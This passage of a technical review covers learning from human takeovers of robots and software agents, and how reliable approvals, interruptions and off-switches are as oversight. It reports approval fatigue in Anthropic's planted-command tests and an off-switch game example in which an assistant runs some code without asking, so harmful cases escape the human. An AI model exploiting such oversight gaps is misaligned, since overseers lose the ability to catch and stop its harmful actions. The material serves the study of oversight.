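| Ignored it | 152.8 | 190.9 |
| Knew the trainer's habit | 65.0 | 51.3 |
| Inferred the habit | 68.7 | 76.2 |
| Assumed the opposite habit | usually failed | usually failed |

Ignoring silence more than doubled the training time, but misinterpreting it usually prevented learning. The simulated trainers behaved exactly as the algorithm's model assumes, which favours the algorithm. With real volunteers, I-SABL learned the complete behaviour in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for a version that ignored silence.

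A similar method could work for takeovers. Once the overseer has corrected a mistake in some situation, the right action there is known, and researchers could use later logs to count how often the overseer lets the same mistake pass. But they would have few corrections to start from in places such as mid-road, where the overseer misses most errors.

I-SABL also assumes that a trainer's habits stay fixed during a session. One of the trainers said they let early mistakes pass because the dog was new to the task, and punished later ones. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) describes trainers who gradually stop praising good actions as the agent adopts them. Silence after a correct action then becomes more common as training succeeds, and a learner that still expects praise could mistake the silence for criticism.

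### Approvals and interruptions in software agents

People who supervise software agents often stop checking individual actions. The technology news site The Decoder reported on Anthropic's February 2026 study of its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had completed about 750 sessions. The share of turns that users interrupted also rose with experience, from 5% to 9%.

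These trends are compatible. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one before it runs, while someone who has turned approval off can object only by interrupting. An uninterrupted turn therefore means that a person clicked to approve the actions if approval was on. If it was off, the person may have watched and been satisfied, or may not have watched at all.

Even an explicit approval may be weak evidence that an action is safe. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of requests to carry out an action but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness. To measure directly how often people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic had a research company pay 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each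 session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, and the company used this result to justify making the check the default. If 1 command in 100 is dangerous and people approve every harmless one, an approved command still has a 0.87% chance of being dangerous at the average refusal rate, and a 0.95% chance at the rate seen after 50 or more requests.

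The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and their own code was not at risk, so they may have been more or less careful than they would be at work. The decline during a session fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

To predict when people would step in, Guo and colleagues recorded 20 people who each worked through 20 web tasks with an agent they could pause or override. One group, whom they called hands-off, never intervened, even though ten of their tasks were standard ones that everyone was given. Unless the agent happened to work flawlessly for this group, they caught almost none of its mistakes, and their inaction was not a sign of approval.

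The team left this group out and trained models on the rest. Users intervened at 14.7% of the test steps, and the best model was no more accurate than always predicting no intervention, which was right 85.3% of the time. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is more useful here. On interventions, the best model scored 0.302, compared with 0.257 for predicting an intervention at every step. With only 1,247 training steps, a weak result is not surprising, and larger datasets or newer models might give better results. But if analysts cannot predict who would have stepped in and when, they cannot calculate how much a particular uninterrupted step is worth.

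### Being left on in the off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a theoretical argument about machines that people can switch off, depends on the same inference. In it, a robot aims to maximise value to a human but does not know the value of the action it is considering. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or announce the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

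A rational human who knows the action's value switches the robot off exactly when the action would do harm. If the human leaves the robot on, the action must be good, so the robot never loses by waiting for the decision. This conclusion depends on the human catching every harmful action and never stopping a good one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then considered a human who makes mistakes and allows an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). A larger β means more random decisions. Suppose the action is worth either +1 or −1, and the robot is 90% sure that it is worth +1. With β = 1, the human allows a good action 73% of the time and a bad one 27% of the time. Being left on therefore raises the robot's confidence from 90% to 96%, but waiting is not worthwhile:

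| Robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.80 |
| Wait for a rational human | 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 |
| Wait for the human with β = 1 | 0.9 × 0.73 − 0.1 × 0.27 = 0.63 |

The human's mistaken interruptions do more harm than their correct ones prevent. In the paper's example, a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool alone, and it would be irresponsible to put an off switch within the toddler's reach. If the toddler presses the switch at random, the fact that the car is still on is no evidence of how well it is driving.

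A rational human can also approve harmful actions if they lack information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which an AI assistant has code for deleting files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code suits version 1.0 (legacy) or 2.0 (modern). All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

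| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best rule is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0. Approval raises the expected value of running the code from 0.5 to 2 but leaves the chance of harm at one half. The human is attentive, rational and free to refuse, but still cannot single out the harmful cases.

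In the best joint strategy, the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. This raises the average payoff from 1 to 1.75. Every approval is then correct, because the human approves only on version 2.0 and the assistant asks only about modern code, which suits that version. But the assistant also runs legacy code on version 2.0, where it does harm, and the human has no chance to stop it. How much we can learn from an approval therefore depends on which actions the assistant submits, as well as on who approves them.

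### Unlabelled steps, weak approval and audits

The most cautious way to handle uninterrupted steps is to treat them as unlabelled, as HG-DAgger does. This avoids labelling a missed error as a good action, but it discards information, such as the tenfold drop in the odds of an error near the edge.

Evidence that this information helps is encouraging but limited. In Korkmaz and Bıyık's simulations, MILE was the best or joint best method on all four tasks when every method had the same number of interventions, tying with HG-DAgger on the lunar lander. However, the simulated overseers followed MILE's own model, so the learner's assumptions about their inaction were correct. When a real person supervised the block task, the robot trained with MILE reached 80% success after four rounds of training while the other methods struggled to improve, according to a summary from the University of Southern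 California, where the method originated.

Another option is to count uninterrupted steps as weak approval, but it is difficult to choose how much weight to give them. On a logarithmic scale, the evidence from one uninterrupted step near the edge is 22 times as strong as that from one in mid-road. Giving all uninterrupted steps the same weight therefore overstates the evidence where the overseer misses most errors, or understates it where the overseer is alert. Mandlekar and colleagues found that mixing in the robot's own steps had a stabilising effect, but this effect does not depend on anyone having approved those steps.

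Choosing suitable weights requires an estimate of the catch rate, which can't be calculated from the log alone. Someone could estimate it with a random audit, by reviewing a random sample of uninterrupted steps and marking the errors. In the two-zone example, a full review would find an average of 16.2 missed errors in mid-road, alongside 1.8 takeovers, which gives the catch rate of 10%. A random sample would give the same answer with some statistical noise, because the choice of steps doesn't depend on what the overseer noticed. The audit would also provide corrections for errors that the overseer missed.

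The takeover methods described so far do not include such an audit, although DAgger's labelling of every state amounts to a complete one. The time it takes to review steps is a likely obstacle. Near the edge, a reviewer could check all 64 uninterrupted steps and expect to find four errors. In mid-road, where 1.8% of uninterrupted steps are wrong, estimating that rate to within one percentage point would require checking about 680 randomly chosen steps from a longer log.

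Planting known errors, as Anthropic did, avoids the need to search for rare ones. Its 1,053 planted commands were enough to estimate the catch rate to within about two percentage points. But the result applies only to errors as noticeable as the planted ones. Planting errors in a real car's driving could also hurt someone, so it is safer to plant them in a simulator or in a request that the system will not carry out.

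A reviewer working from recordings can see what happened next, which the original overseer could not. This makes it easier to spot errors when the overseer reacted slowly or waited to see whether the agent would recover, or when the harm appeared later. Reviewers get tired too, so an audit could include planted errors to measure how many the reviewer misses.

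## Thresholds that differ between overseers and within one overseer

An audit measures one overseer's catch rate over one period, and the result may not hold for another overseer, or for the same one a week later. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much takeover timing varies when the robot's behaviour stays the same. They collected 100 videos of π0, a robot model of the same kind as π0.5, failing at 52 manipulation tasks. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would have taken over.

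For both operators, more than half of the marked times differed by more than 10 frames (a third of a second at 30 frames per second). One operator was much less consistent than the other, with 39% of that operator's times differing by 20 to 50 frames and 13% by more than 100 frames, or over 3.3 seconds. A robot running at ten steps per second takes 33 steps in that time, so a method that penalises the step before a takeover could penalise very different actions for the same failure.

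The operators could not take over, and from the second viewing on they knew how each attempt would end, so live takeovers could be more or less consistent than this. Every video showed a failure, so the study measured when people step in but not how often they let a failure pass.

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 participants as they supervised a simulated tracked robot exploring four tunnels. Everyone saw the same recorded run until they stepped in, which they could do once per run by giving the robot a new point to drive to. The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and 5 experienced participants. Novices tended to react to obvious signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping near a wall, while people who knew robots better gave it more time to recover.

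Expertise had a smaller effect than the choice of tunnel (partial eta squared of 0.10 versus 0.31). The reported degrees of freedom suggest that the analysis treated all 108 runs as independent, although each person supplied four, so the evidence for a difference between the groups is weaker than the p-value of 0.006 implies.

### Learning from inconsistent timing

*ValueFormer* (2026), a method for detecting robot failures, accounts for late takeovers by starting the "bad" label 1.5 seconds before the operator takes control. It ignores the 3.5 seconds before that, when it is unclear whether the robot was already failing. Only 20% of its training frames come from takeovers, because takeover labels are noisier than hand-added ones. A fixed shift corrects for a typical delay but not for variation around it, so if the same operator steps in three seconds later on another day, the label also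 starts three seconds later.

Zhang and colleagues left the labels where they were and changed the critic. Their robot receives +10 for success and −1 for the step just before a takeover or for a safety violation. Since the same action may or may not lead to a takeover, its return (the discounted sum of these rewards) has a mixed distribution:

p(Z | s, a) = Σ p(ξ | s, a) · p(Z | s, a, ξ).

Z is the return, ξ is a possible pattern of future takeovers, and the sum runs over all such patterns. An ordinary critic learns only the average of Z. GAINS trains two networks that each estimate 25 quantiles, values below which a given share of the returns falls. To choose an action, the robot samples several candidates from its policy, averages each candidate's quantiles below a cutoff, and takes the one with the highest average. The cutoff was 50% or 70%, depending on the task.

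Suppose action A earns 8 if nobody interrupts and −1 if the overseer steps in, each half the time, while action B always earns 3. A averages 3.5, so an ordinary critic ranks A higher. With a 50% cutoff, A scores −1 and B scores 3, so GAINS chooses B. In effect, the robot plans for the overseer's stricter days. This caution slowed learning on a simple cube-picking task when the cutoff was 10%.

In the four simulated tasks, people decided when to take over but a trained program supplied the corrections, so the operators' skill at steering did not affect the results. GAINS reached 94% success at arranging three boxes, the task whose length made it hardest to supervise. Zhang and colleagues report this as an improvement of 44% over RLIF. When they disturbed the trained robots, for example with bursts of random movement, GAINS recovered in 80.3% of trials on average. On real robots, it learned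 to pick up a spoon and plug in a USB connector with over 90% success within 35 to 60 minutes. RLIF did poorly with the connector, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that operators who could not see it clearly took over late or at the wrong moments.

It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from handling inconsistent timing, because no experiment compared consistent and inconsistent overseers. On the box task, removing the lower-tail choice of actions reduced success by 13.4%. Zhang and colleagues had also changed the training loss because success rewards are large and rare, and removing that change reduced success on the task by 30.7%. GAINS may also have had an advantage on the box task and a rope-straightening task, because the programs that supplied corrections for them had been trained with GAINS.

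Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that GAINS does not identify the delay itself. Returns can vary because the overseer is erratic, or because the same push sometimes moves a box to its goal and sometimes out of the workspace. The critic learns the combined spread from both sources, so an analyst cannot use it to tell whether a particular takeover was late.

### Strict, lax and inconsistent overseers

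Simulated overseers let researchers set the threshold exactly. In the EIL study, Spencer and colleagues built a driving expert that followed EIL's rule, taking control whenever the learner's action scored above a set threshold. They tried five thresholds between −1 and 1 and compared the learner's errors and the number of expert samples it had used after 200 steps.

An intermediate threshold worked best. A very strict expert kept the car out of trouble, so the learner saw few of its own mistakes and took more of the expert's time. At the extreme, the expert always drives and the method becomes behaviour cloning. A very lax expert almost never stepped in, so the learner received neither corrections nor demonstrations. The best threshold is specific to this simulated driver, but the same trade-off should arise wherever the learner needs both to make mistakes and to have them corrected.

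All five of these experts were consistent. The person who supervised the real car had also been trained to step in at about the same level of danger everywhere on the track. Spencer and colleagues then tested an inconsistent expert in a racing game, where a neural network both drove as the expert and decided when to intervene. The network often gave very different scores to situations that looked alike. EIL and HG-DAgger learned quickly at first but then stopped improving, which Spencer and colleagues attributed to the expert's inconsistency. They did not run the game with a consistent expert, so the network's imperfect driving may have contributed.

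EIL's penalties show how inconsistency can do this kind of damage. Suppose the overseer's takeovers mark one manoeuvre as bad 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the learner can score each separately. With the threshold B at 0, a positive score Q for the first manoeuvre incurs an average penalty of 0.1 × Q, because the overseer lets it pass 10% of the time. A negative score incurs an average penalty of 0.9 times its size. The average penalty is therefore lowest at 0. The same is true of the second manoeuvre, so both get the same score even though the overseer is nine times as likely to stop the first. A logistic loss would preserve the difference because it fits the probability that a manoeuvre is marked as bad.

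Spencer and colleagues thought a novice might supervise this inconsistently, but in the tunnel study, novices' timing varied less than other participants'. A novice's threshold may be strict and fairly stable, while experienced people may vary more because they make finer judgements about whether the robot will recover.

### Takeover rates that rank policies wrongly

Differences in strictness also affect evaluation, because teams often use the takeover rate to measure progress. Suppose two policies, P and Q, have different overseers, one strict and one lax. The value gap at a step is the amount by which the agent's action is worse than the best one. The strict overseer takes over when the gap is above 1, and the lax one when it is above 3.

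| Policy | Gap of 0 | Gap of 2 | Gap of 4 | Mean gap | Stopped by strict overseer | Stopped by lax overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.4 | 20% | 0% |
| Q | 60% | 30% | 10% | 1.0 | 40% | 10% |

If the strict overseer watches P and the lax one watches Q, P is stopped 20% of the time and Q 10%. Q looks twice as good, although its mean gap is two and a half times as large. The same error can occur with one overseer, if the overseer's threshold rises from 1 to 3 while the agent's policy deteriorates from P to Q. The takeover rate then halves, and the training appears to be working.

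Having the same overseer watch both policies gives the right order here, but it can fail for other policies because a takeover rate measures how often errors exceed a threshold, not by how much. For example, a policy R could have a gap of 0 in 95% of steps and 20 in the other 5%. Its mean gap is 1.0, the same as Q's, but either overseer stops it only 5% of the time. The strict overseer stops R less often than P, while the lax one stops R more often than P.

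Several overseers with known thresholds would provide more information than one. The mean gap equals the area under the curve of takeover rate against threshold:

mean gap = ∫₀^∞ P(gap > t) dt.

For Q, the rate is 40% for thresholds from 0 to 2 and 10% from 2 to 4, which gives 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0. In practice, nobody knows where a person's threshold lies on such a scale, for the reasons given in the earlier discussion of identification.

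Teegavarapu and colleagues used the share of human control to compare their method with a baseline on two real tasks. The share fell from 25.2% to 18.1% when a two-armed robot put a bottle into a backpack, and from 23.8% to 10.7% when it poured coffee beans from a test tube. These figures measure the effort people spent, whatever their thresholds were. They are evidence of better robot behaviour only if the overseers applied the same standard in both runs, so it matters that the team also tested the trained policies without human help.

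### Standards that change during training

Zhu and colleagues expected overseers to become more tolerant as they came to trust the agent, so they gave each expert a low target threshold at first and raised it after a fixed number of takeovers. The experts treated the target as guidance and afterwards reported the threshold they had actually applied. The targets were the rough labels that made the researchers' method less effective on the simulated highway. The threshold a team asks its overseers to apply may therefore be a poor substitute for the one they use.

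A changing threshold also limits which parts of the log a learner can compare. Suppose an early takeover implies that the accumulated error was above 1, and a later stretch without a takeover implies that it was at most 3. Either error could be the larger one. As overseers raise their thresholds, their early takeovers become harder to compare with later stretches in which they didn't intervene.

Sometimes a team deliberately changes the standard for taking over. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* reports that the timing of takeovers strongly affected how fast robots learned, and sets out a protocol for operators. After a severe deviation, the operator should let the robot explore until time runs out. After five failed episodes in a row, the operator should control the entire next episode. Under these rules, the worst behaviour can go without a takeover, and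 a takeover at the first step reflects the previous five episodes rather than the current state.

The same work acknowledges that operators cannot follow the protocol strictly. For consistency, one person supervised all the online training in its comparison of methods. This removes differences between people, but the results depend on one person's habits, which may change between the first method tested and the last.

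### Supervisors who prefer different actions

Overseers can agree that something is wrong but disagree about what to do. Datta, Hoque and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *IIFL*, using fleets of robots that share a policy and call for human help when they are uncertain. Because the robots' uncertainty triggers the call, the supervisors' thresholds don't affect when they take over, and the supervisors differ only in the actions they demonstrate.

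If one supervisor steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, a network that predicts a single action learns the average and drives straight into the obstacle. IIFL instead learns an energy E(s, a), which is low for actions that fit what some supervisor did, and makes each action's probability proportional to exp(−E(s, a)). Left and right can then both be likely while straight ahead is unlikely.

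The rule for when to call for help also has to change. Disagreement between networks can be misleading, because two networks that have each learned to go either left or right may choose different sides without being uncertain. Datta and colleagues therefore compare the networks' whole distributions of actions, using the Jeffreys divergence.

They tested the method on four robot arms that pushed blocks around an obstacle. When both routes were equally long, one person always went clockwise and the other anticlockwise. The figures are averages over three trials:

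| Method | Tasks completed | Physical resets |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, ordinary network | 2.0 | 51.0 |
| Behaviour cloning, energy network | 20.3 | 35.3 |
| Interactive training, ordinary network | 7.0 | 47.3 |
| IIFL | 36.3 | 37.0 |

Representing both routes helped more than interaction alone, and combining the two worked best. However, the energy network took 18 times as long to train and 82 times as long to choose an action. The method also assumes that every supervisor is nearly optimal, so it would learn a bad habit shared by several overseers as readily as a good alternative. If people chose when to step in, it would need another way to handle their different thresholds.

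### A supervisor who changes goals

One person's preferences can change as well. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, developed ConformalDAgger to notice when an expert starts wanting something different. The robot keeps an interval around each action it predicts and checks whether the expert's action falls inside whenever it sees one. It then adjusts the interval's half-width q:

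new q = q + (γ/p) × (miss − α).

Here, miss is 1 if the expert's action fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, α is the share of misses the designer accepts, γ is a step size, and p is the chance of seeing the expert's action at that step. With α = 0.1 and γ/p = 0.05, a miss widens the interval by 0.045 and a hit narrows it by 0.005. The interval therefore settles where about one in ten of the expert's actions falls outside it. When the interval becomes too wide, the robot asks for help.

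Between two episodes of a simulation, the expert changed where it wanted a cup to be. With ConformalDAgger, the share of steps with expert input rose at once from about 20% to about 60%. With EnsembleDAgger, which relies on disagreement between networks and a classifier trained to detect unsafe actions, the share stayed near 30%. The methods behaved similarly when the expert's goal did not change. In a test with a real robot that wiped marker lines off a whiteboard, the person switched from straight strokes to zigzags. The robot learned a clearer zigzag with ConformalDAgger than with EnsembleDAgger or a related method, SafeDAgger.

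The experiments changed what the expert wanted but not how readily the expert stepped in. The main simulations fixed the chance of an unrequested intervention at 20%, and in the whiteboard task the interface produced that rate by prompting the person at random. If only an overseer's threshold rises, the corrections themselves stay the same, so this test cannot detect the change.

Real takeovers could also distort the calculation. An overseer who steps in only after errors gives the robot feedback only on its misses. If the calculation treats the chance of an intervention, p, as constant, these misses widen the robot's interval until it starts asking for help, even if it rarely errs. The formula requires the actual chance of an intervention in each situation, which depends on the overseer's unknown threshold.

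### Random assignment of overseers

Assigning overseers to runs at random is one way to separate an overseer's strictness from the agent's quality. Each overseer then watches, on average, the same mixture of easy and hard runs, so differences in their takeover rates on the same policy reflect the overseers, apart from chance. In the earlier example, if each overseer watches half of P's runs and half of Q's, P is stopped 10% of the time and Q 25%, which ranks them correctly.

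Researchers who study courts have used a similar idea to investigate what would have happened in cases that a decision-maker stopped. A court finds out whether a released defendant commits another crime, but not what a jailed defendant would have done, which is known as the selective-labels problem. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) and Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) relied on the fact that courts assign bail cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are more lenient. One judge might release a defendant whom another would jail, so lenient judges' cases provide information about the outcomes that strict judges prevented. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) formalizes this reasoning by treating the assignment as an instrumental variable, a source of variation that affects the decision but has no other connection to the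 outcome.

For takeovers, leaving the agent in charge corresponds to releasing the defendant, and the missing outcome is whether the agent would have failed without help. Suppose a team randomly assigns a strict or a lax overseer to each run. The runs are of three kinds, which the log does not record:

| Kind of run | Number per 100 | Would fail if left alone | Strict overseer | Lax overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
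| Calm | 60 | 5% | leaves | leaves |
| Doubtful | 30 | 30% | takes over | leaves |
| Dangerous | 10 | 90% | takes over | takes over |

Without help, the agent would fail in 3 + 9 + 9 = 21% of runs. Counting only the runs that an overseer leaves alone underestimates this rate. It gives 3 out of 60, or 5%, for the strict overseer and 12 out of 90, or 13%, for the lax one.

Comparing the two overseers reveals more. The lax one leaves 30 more runs alone and sees 9 more failures, so the agent fails in 9/30 = 30% of the runs on which they disagree. The general formula that Chen and colleagues use reduces to this ratio when there are two overseers:

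P(failure | X) = Cov(D·Y, Z | X) / Cov(D, Z | X).

X is the recorded features of the run, Z is the overseer, D is 1 if the overseer leaves the agent in charge, and Y is 1 if the agent then fails. The ratio equals the overall failure rate only if the overseers' disagreement about a run is unrelated to how likely the agent is to fail in it. Chen and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many applications. Here the ratio is 30%, while the overall failure rate is 21%, because the overseers disagree only about doubtful runs.

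Without it, the data still give a range for the agent's failure rate. The lax overseer's runs contain 12 known failures and 10 unknown outcomes per 100, so the rate lies between 12% and 22%. The strict overseer's runs put it between 3% and 43%. Random assignment makes the true rate the same in both groups, so the narrower range applies to both. An even laxer overseer would narrow it further, but only by letting the agent fail more often. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also gives only a range when the decision-maker sees things that the data do not record.

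The method has several other requirements, some of which are harder to meet with robots than in court:

- Overseers must differ in how often they step in under similar conditions. If they all have the same threshold, there is nothing to compare.
- The assignment must be unrelated to anything hidden that affects the outcome. A team that gives its hardest runs to its best operator violates this.
- The overseer must affect the outcome only through the decision to take over. One early takeover changes every later state in the run, and retraining on it changes the agent. A team could deal with both problems by keeping the policy fixed and recording only whether the overseer ever steps in during a run.
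- For an exact estimate, every kind of run needs some chance of being left alone. Dangerous runs in the example have none, and nobody should create that chance on a public road.

Interpreting the 30% as the failure rate in runs where the overseers disagree also requires the strict overseer to stop every run that the lax one would stop. This condition, called monotonicity, fails if overseers differ in accuracy as well as strictness. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example with three judges who each decide the cases of 600 negligent and 400 diligent people:

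| Judge | Negligent people found liable | Diligent people found liable | All people found liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% | 59% |
| 2 | 70% | 30% | 54% |
| 3 | 55% | 45% | 51% |

Judge 1 finds the most people liable and so appears the strictest, but makes the fewest mistaken findings against diligent people. Compared with judge 3, judge 1 finds 240 more negligent people liable and 160 fewer diligent ones. An analyst who sees only the net difference of 80 would conclude that judge 1 finds everyone liable whom judge 3 does, plus 80 more people. Similarly, an attentive overseer may take over more often than a distracted one while interrupting fewer good actions.

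No published study appears to have applied this method to takeover data. A simpler first step would be to have all of a team's overseers watch the same recordings, as Zhang and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues did. Differences in timing must then come from the overseers, and the team could repeat the exercise during training to check whether their standards are changing. The exercise would not show what the robot would have done without help, and people may be more patient with a recording than with a real arm about to hit a table.

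## When the overseer acts on information the agent lacks

An overseer and an agent often receive different information. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives the example of car horns and screeching tyres, which human drivers can hear but a self-driving car that relies on cameras or lidar ignores. If such a sound makes the driver take over, the log contains the correction but not the sound that caused it.

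### A hazard the camera misses

Suppose a car's camera records 1,000 images that all look alike. For 50 of them (5%), there is a hazard that only the driver can see, such as a cyclist about to come out from behind a van. The driver takes over and brakes whenever there is a hazard, and otherwise lets the car drive on. The penalty is 10 for missing a hazard and 1 for braking needlessly.

| Behaviour | Cost with a hazard | Cost without one | Average cost |
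|---|---|---|---|
| Driver who sees the hazard | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always drive on | 10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Always brake | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |

The car can't tell the images apart, so the best it can do is drive on every time. A learner trained on takeovers alone will always brake, because "brake" is the only label it ever gets for this image. Adding uninterrupted steps changes the answer, but the result depends on how the team mixes the data and how the learner uses it:

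| Training data | Share labelled "brake" | Learned behaviour | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers only | 100% | always brakes | 0.95 |
| Half takeovers, half uninterrupted steps | 50% | brakes at random half the time | 0.73 |
| All steps, copying the frequencies | 5% | brakes at random 5% of the time | 0.52 |
| All steps, copying the commonest action | 5% | always drives on | 0.50 |

The learner trained on all steps gets the right answer only because hazards are rare. It doesn't weigh the expected losses from driving on and braking. Braking is better when hazards appear in more than one in eleven images. If they appeared in 20% of images, the expected loss would be 2 for driving on and 0.8 for braking, but "drive on" would still be the most common label, so this learner would wrongly drive on. The learner trained only on takeovers would by accident make the correct choice to brake.

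In a causal graph of the example, an arrow runs from the hazard to braking because the driver reacts to the hazard. The hazard and braking each have an arrow to the cost. No arrow connects the hazard to the image, so the image cannot serve as a proxy for the hazard.

The hazard therefore distorts any comparison of the two actions. In the log, the driver brakes only when there is a hazard and the car drives on only when there is none, so both actions have an average cost of zero. If the car chose for itself, braking would cost 0.95 on average. Statisticians write the average in the log as E[cost | brake] = 0 and the average when the car chooses as E[cost | do(brake)] = 0.95, where "do" means setting an action regardless of what normally causes it.

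### When imitation is still possible

Missing information does not always prevent imitation. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, used causal graphs to work out when a learner can match an expert's results without seeing any rewards. Behaviour cloning is enough in the simplest case, where the learner receives every input the expert uses and no hidden factor affects both the action and the outcome.

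A learner with fewer inputs needs a set Z of recorded variables that accounts for every link between the action X and the outcome Y except the action's own effect. To test a candidate set, an analyst deletes the arrows that start at X in the causal graph and checks whether X and Y are independent given Z. Zhang and colleagues call this the π-backdoor criterion and prove that it is necessary and sufficient when the analyst knows only the graph.

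The hazard example fails the test because the path from braking back to the hazard and on to the cost stays open whatever the camera records. The example would pass if the driver braked out of habit near a landmark that was outside the camera's view and had no bearing on the danger. A car that braked equally often at random would then have the same average cost as the driver.

In one example from the paper, drones film a motorway from above but do not capture the tail lights of the car in front, which the driver behind uses. With invented values, the driver always earns a reward of 1, while a policy that perfectly copies the driver's action frequencies earns 0.5 on average, the most that any policy limited to the drone's view could earn.

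Extra inputs can also make the learner's outcomes match the expert's less closely. In one experiment, the learner could see whether a car on the left was braking. That car reacted to the same tail light, and the weather affected both its braking and the outcome. Using the car's braking as an input therefore created a link between the learner's action and the outcome that did not come from the action's effect. The distance between the learner's and the expert's outcome distributions was 0.0018 without this input and 0.2937 with it.

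Even when the criterion fails, the data sometimes allow imitation. If the action affects the outcome only through a recorded variable, a learner may be able to choose actions that give this variable the same distribution as under the expert. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extended the criterion to tasks with many decisions. All these results require a causal graph, which the log alone does not generally determine.

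### Evidence from the agent's own past actions

A hidden factor that lasts for a while can leave traces in the history. If the driver feels ice through the steering wheel and brakes repeatedly, a learner with a memory can infer the ice from the braking. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why this memory can mislead the agent after deployment. The past actions in the training data came from someone who knew about the ice, but after deployment they come from the agent, which did not know. A learner trained only on recordings still infers ice from the braking, even when the braking was its own.

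Suppose 5% of drives are on ice, and the driver brakes at 90% of steps on ice and 1% of steps elsewhere. Seeing the driver brake once multiplies the odds of ice by 90 and raises its probability from 5% to 83%. If the agent itself happens to brake once, it also estimates the probability of ice at 83%, although the correct figure is still 5%. It is then likely to brake again, which appears to be further evidence of ice.

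Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. In their notation, θ is the hidden factor, a is an action and o is what the agent observes afterwards:

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The formula should include the term P(a | θ) only for actions that the expert chose. The agent can learn about θ from the results of its own actions, such as the wheels slipping, but not from having chosen them.

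They demonstrated the effect with five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. If the learner mistakes its own choice for the expert's, playing a machine multiplies the odds that it is the best one, compared with any particular alternative, by 6. Getting no payout divides those odds by only 3, so they double overall even though the machine didn't pay.

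In two of the three 20-round runs shown, this learner settled on a wrong machine. With the corrected formula, it mostly played the best machine by the end of all three.

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar problem with five options over 2,000 steps. In the settings where cloning failed, the learner picked an option at random and repeated it indefinitely, so it was right in one case out of five. Small changes in noise could determine whether cloning worked. Cloning worked in more settings when the expert made more mistakes, because the expert's histories then looked more like the learner's.

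Takeover data can also mislead a learner with a memory, because the absence of a takeover carries information during training. If the overseer always takes over on ice, ten steps without a takeover mean there was no ice. Once nobody is watching, the same ten steps are no evidence either way, but the learner may still treat them as a sign that there is no ice. Some of the logs described earlier mark who acted at each step, which separates the human's actions from the agent's, but this does not solve the problem because the agent acted at all ten steps in both cases.

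### Causal confusion

An agent can also repeat its own actions when nothing is hidden. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a car whose camera can see a dashboard light that turns on when someone brakes. A cloned policy can predict the recorded braking well by braking whenever the light is on, but on the road it fails to brake for pedestrians because the light is off. A policy trained with the dashboard covered drives well.

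In this example the pedestrian is in the image, so the learner could have used the right cue. It would learn which cue matters from examples in which the light and the pedestrian point to different actions. When no sensor detects the ice, the learner has no right cue to switch to. The reply by Spencer and colleagues, described earlier, depends on this distinction.

de Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which policies learned to drive in a realistic video game, with or without information about the car's past positions:

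| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy with history predicted the recorded driving better than the one without it but drove worse, so a team that compared the two on held-out recordings would have chosen the wrong one.

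De Haan and colleagues proposed training one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, then finding the subset that works best. To find it, they compared the rewards that the resulting policies earned, or asked an expert about the states where the policies disagreed most. On a simulated hopping robot, comparing rewards identified the true causes within tens of episodes. With expert queries, their method needed far fewer answers than DAgger, which took tens of thousands to reach a similar reward. Expert queries did not help in the Atari games they tried.

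*BPP* (2026) reports that adding past observations still often makes robot policies worse, and addresses this by giving the policy only a few meaningful frames from the past.

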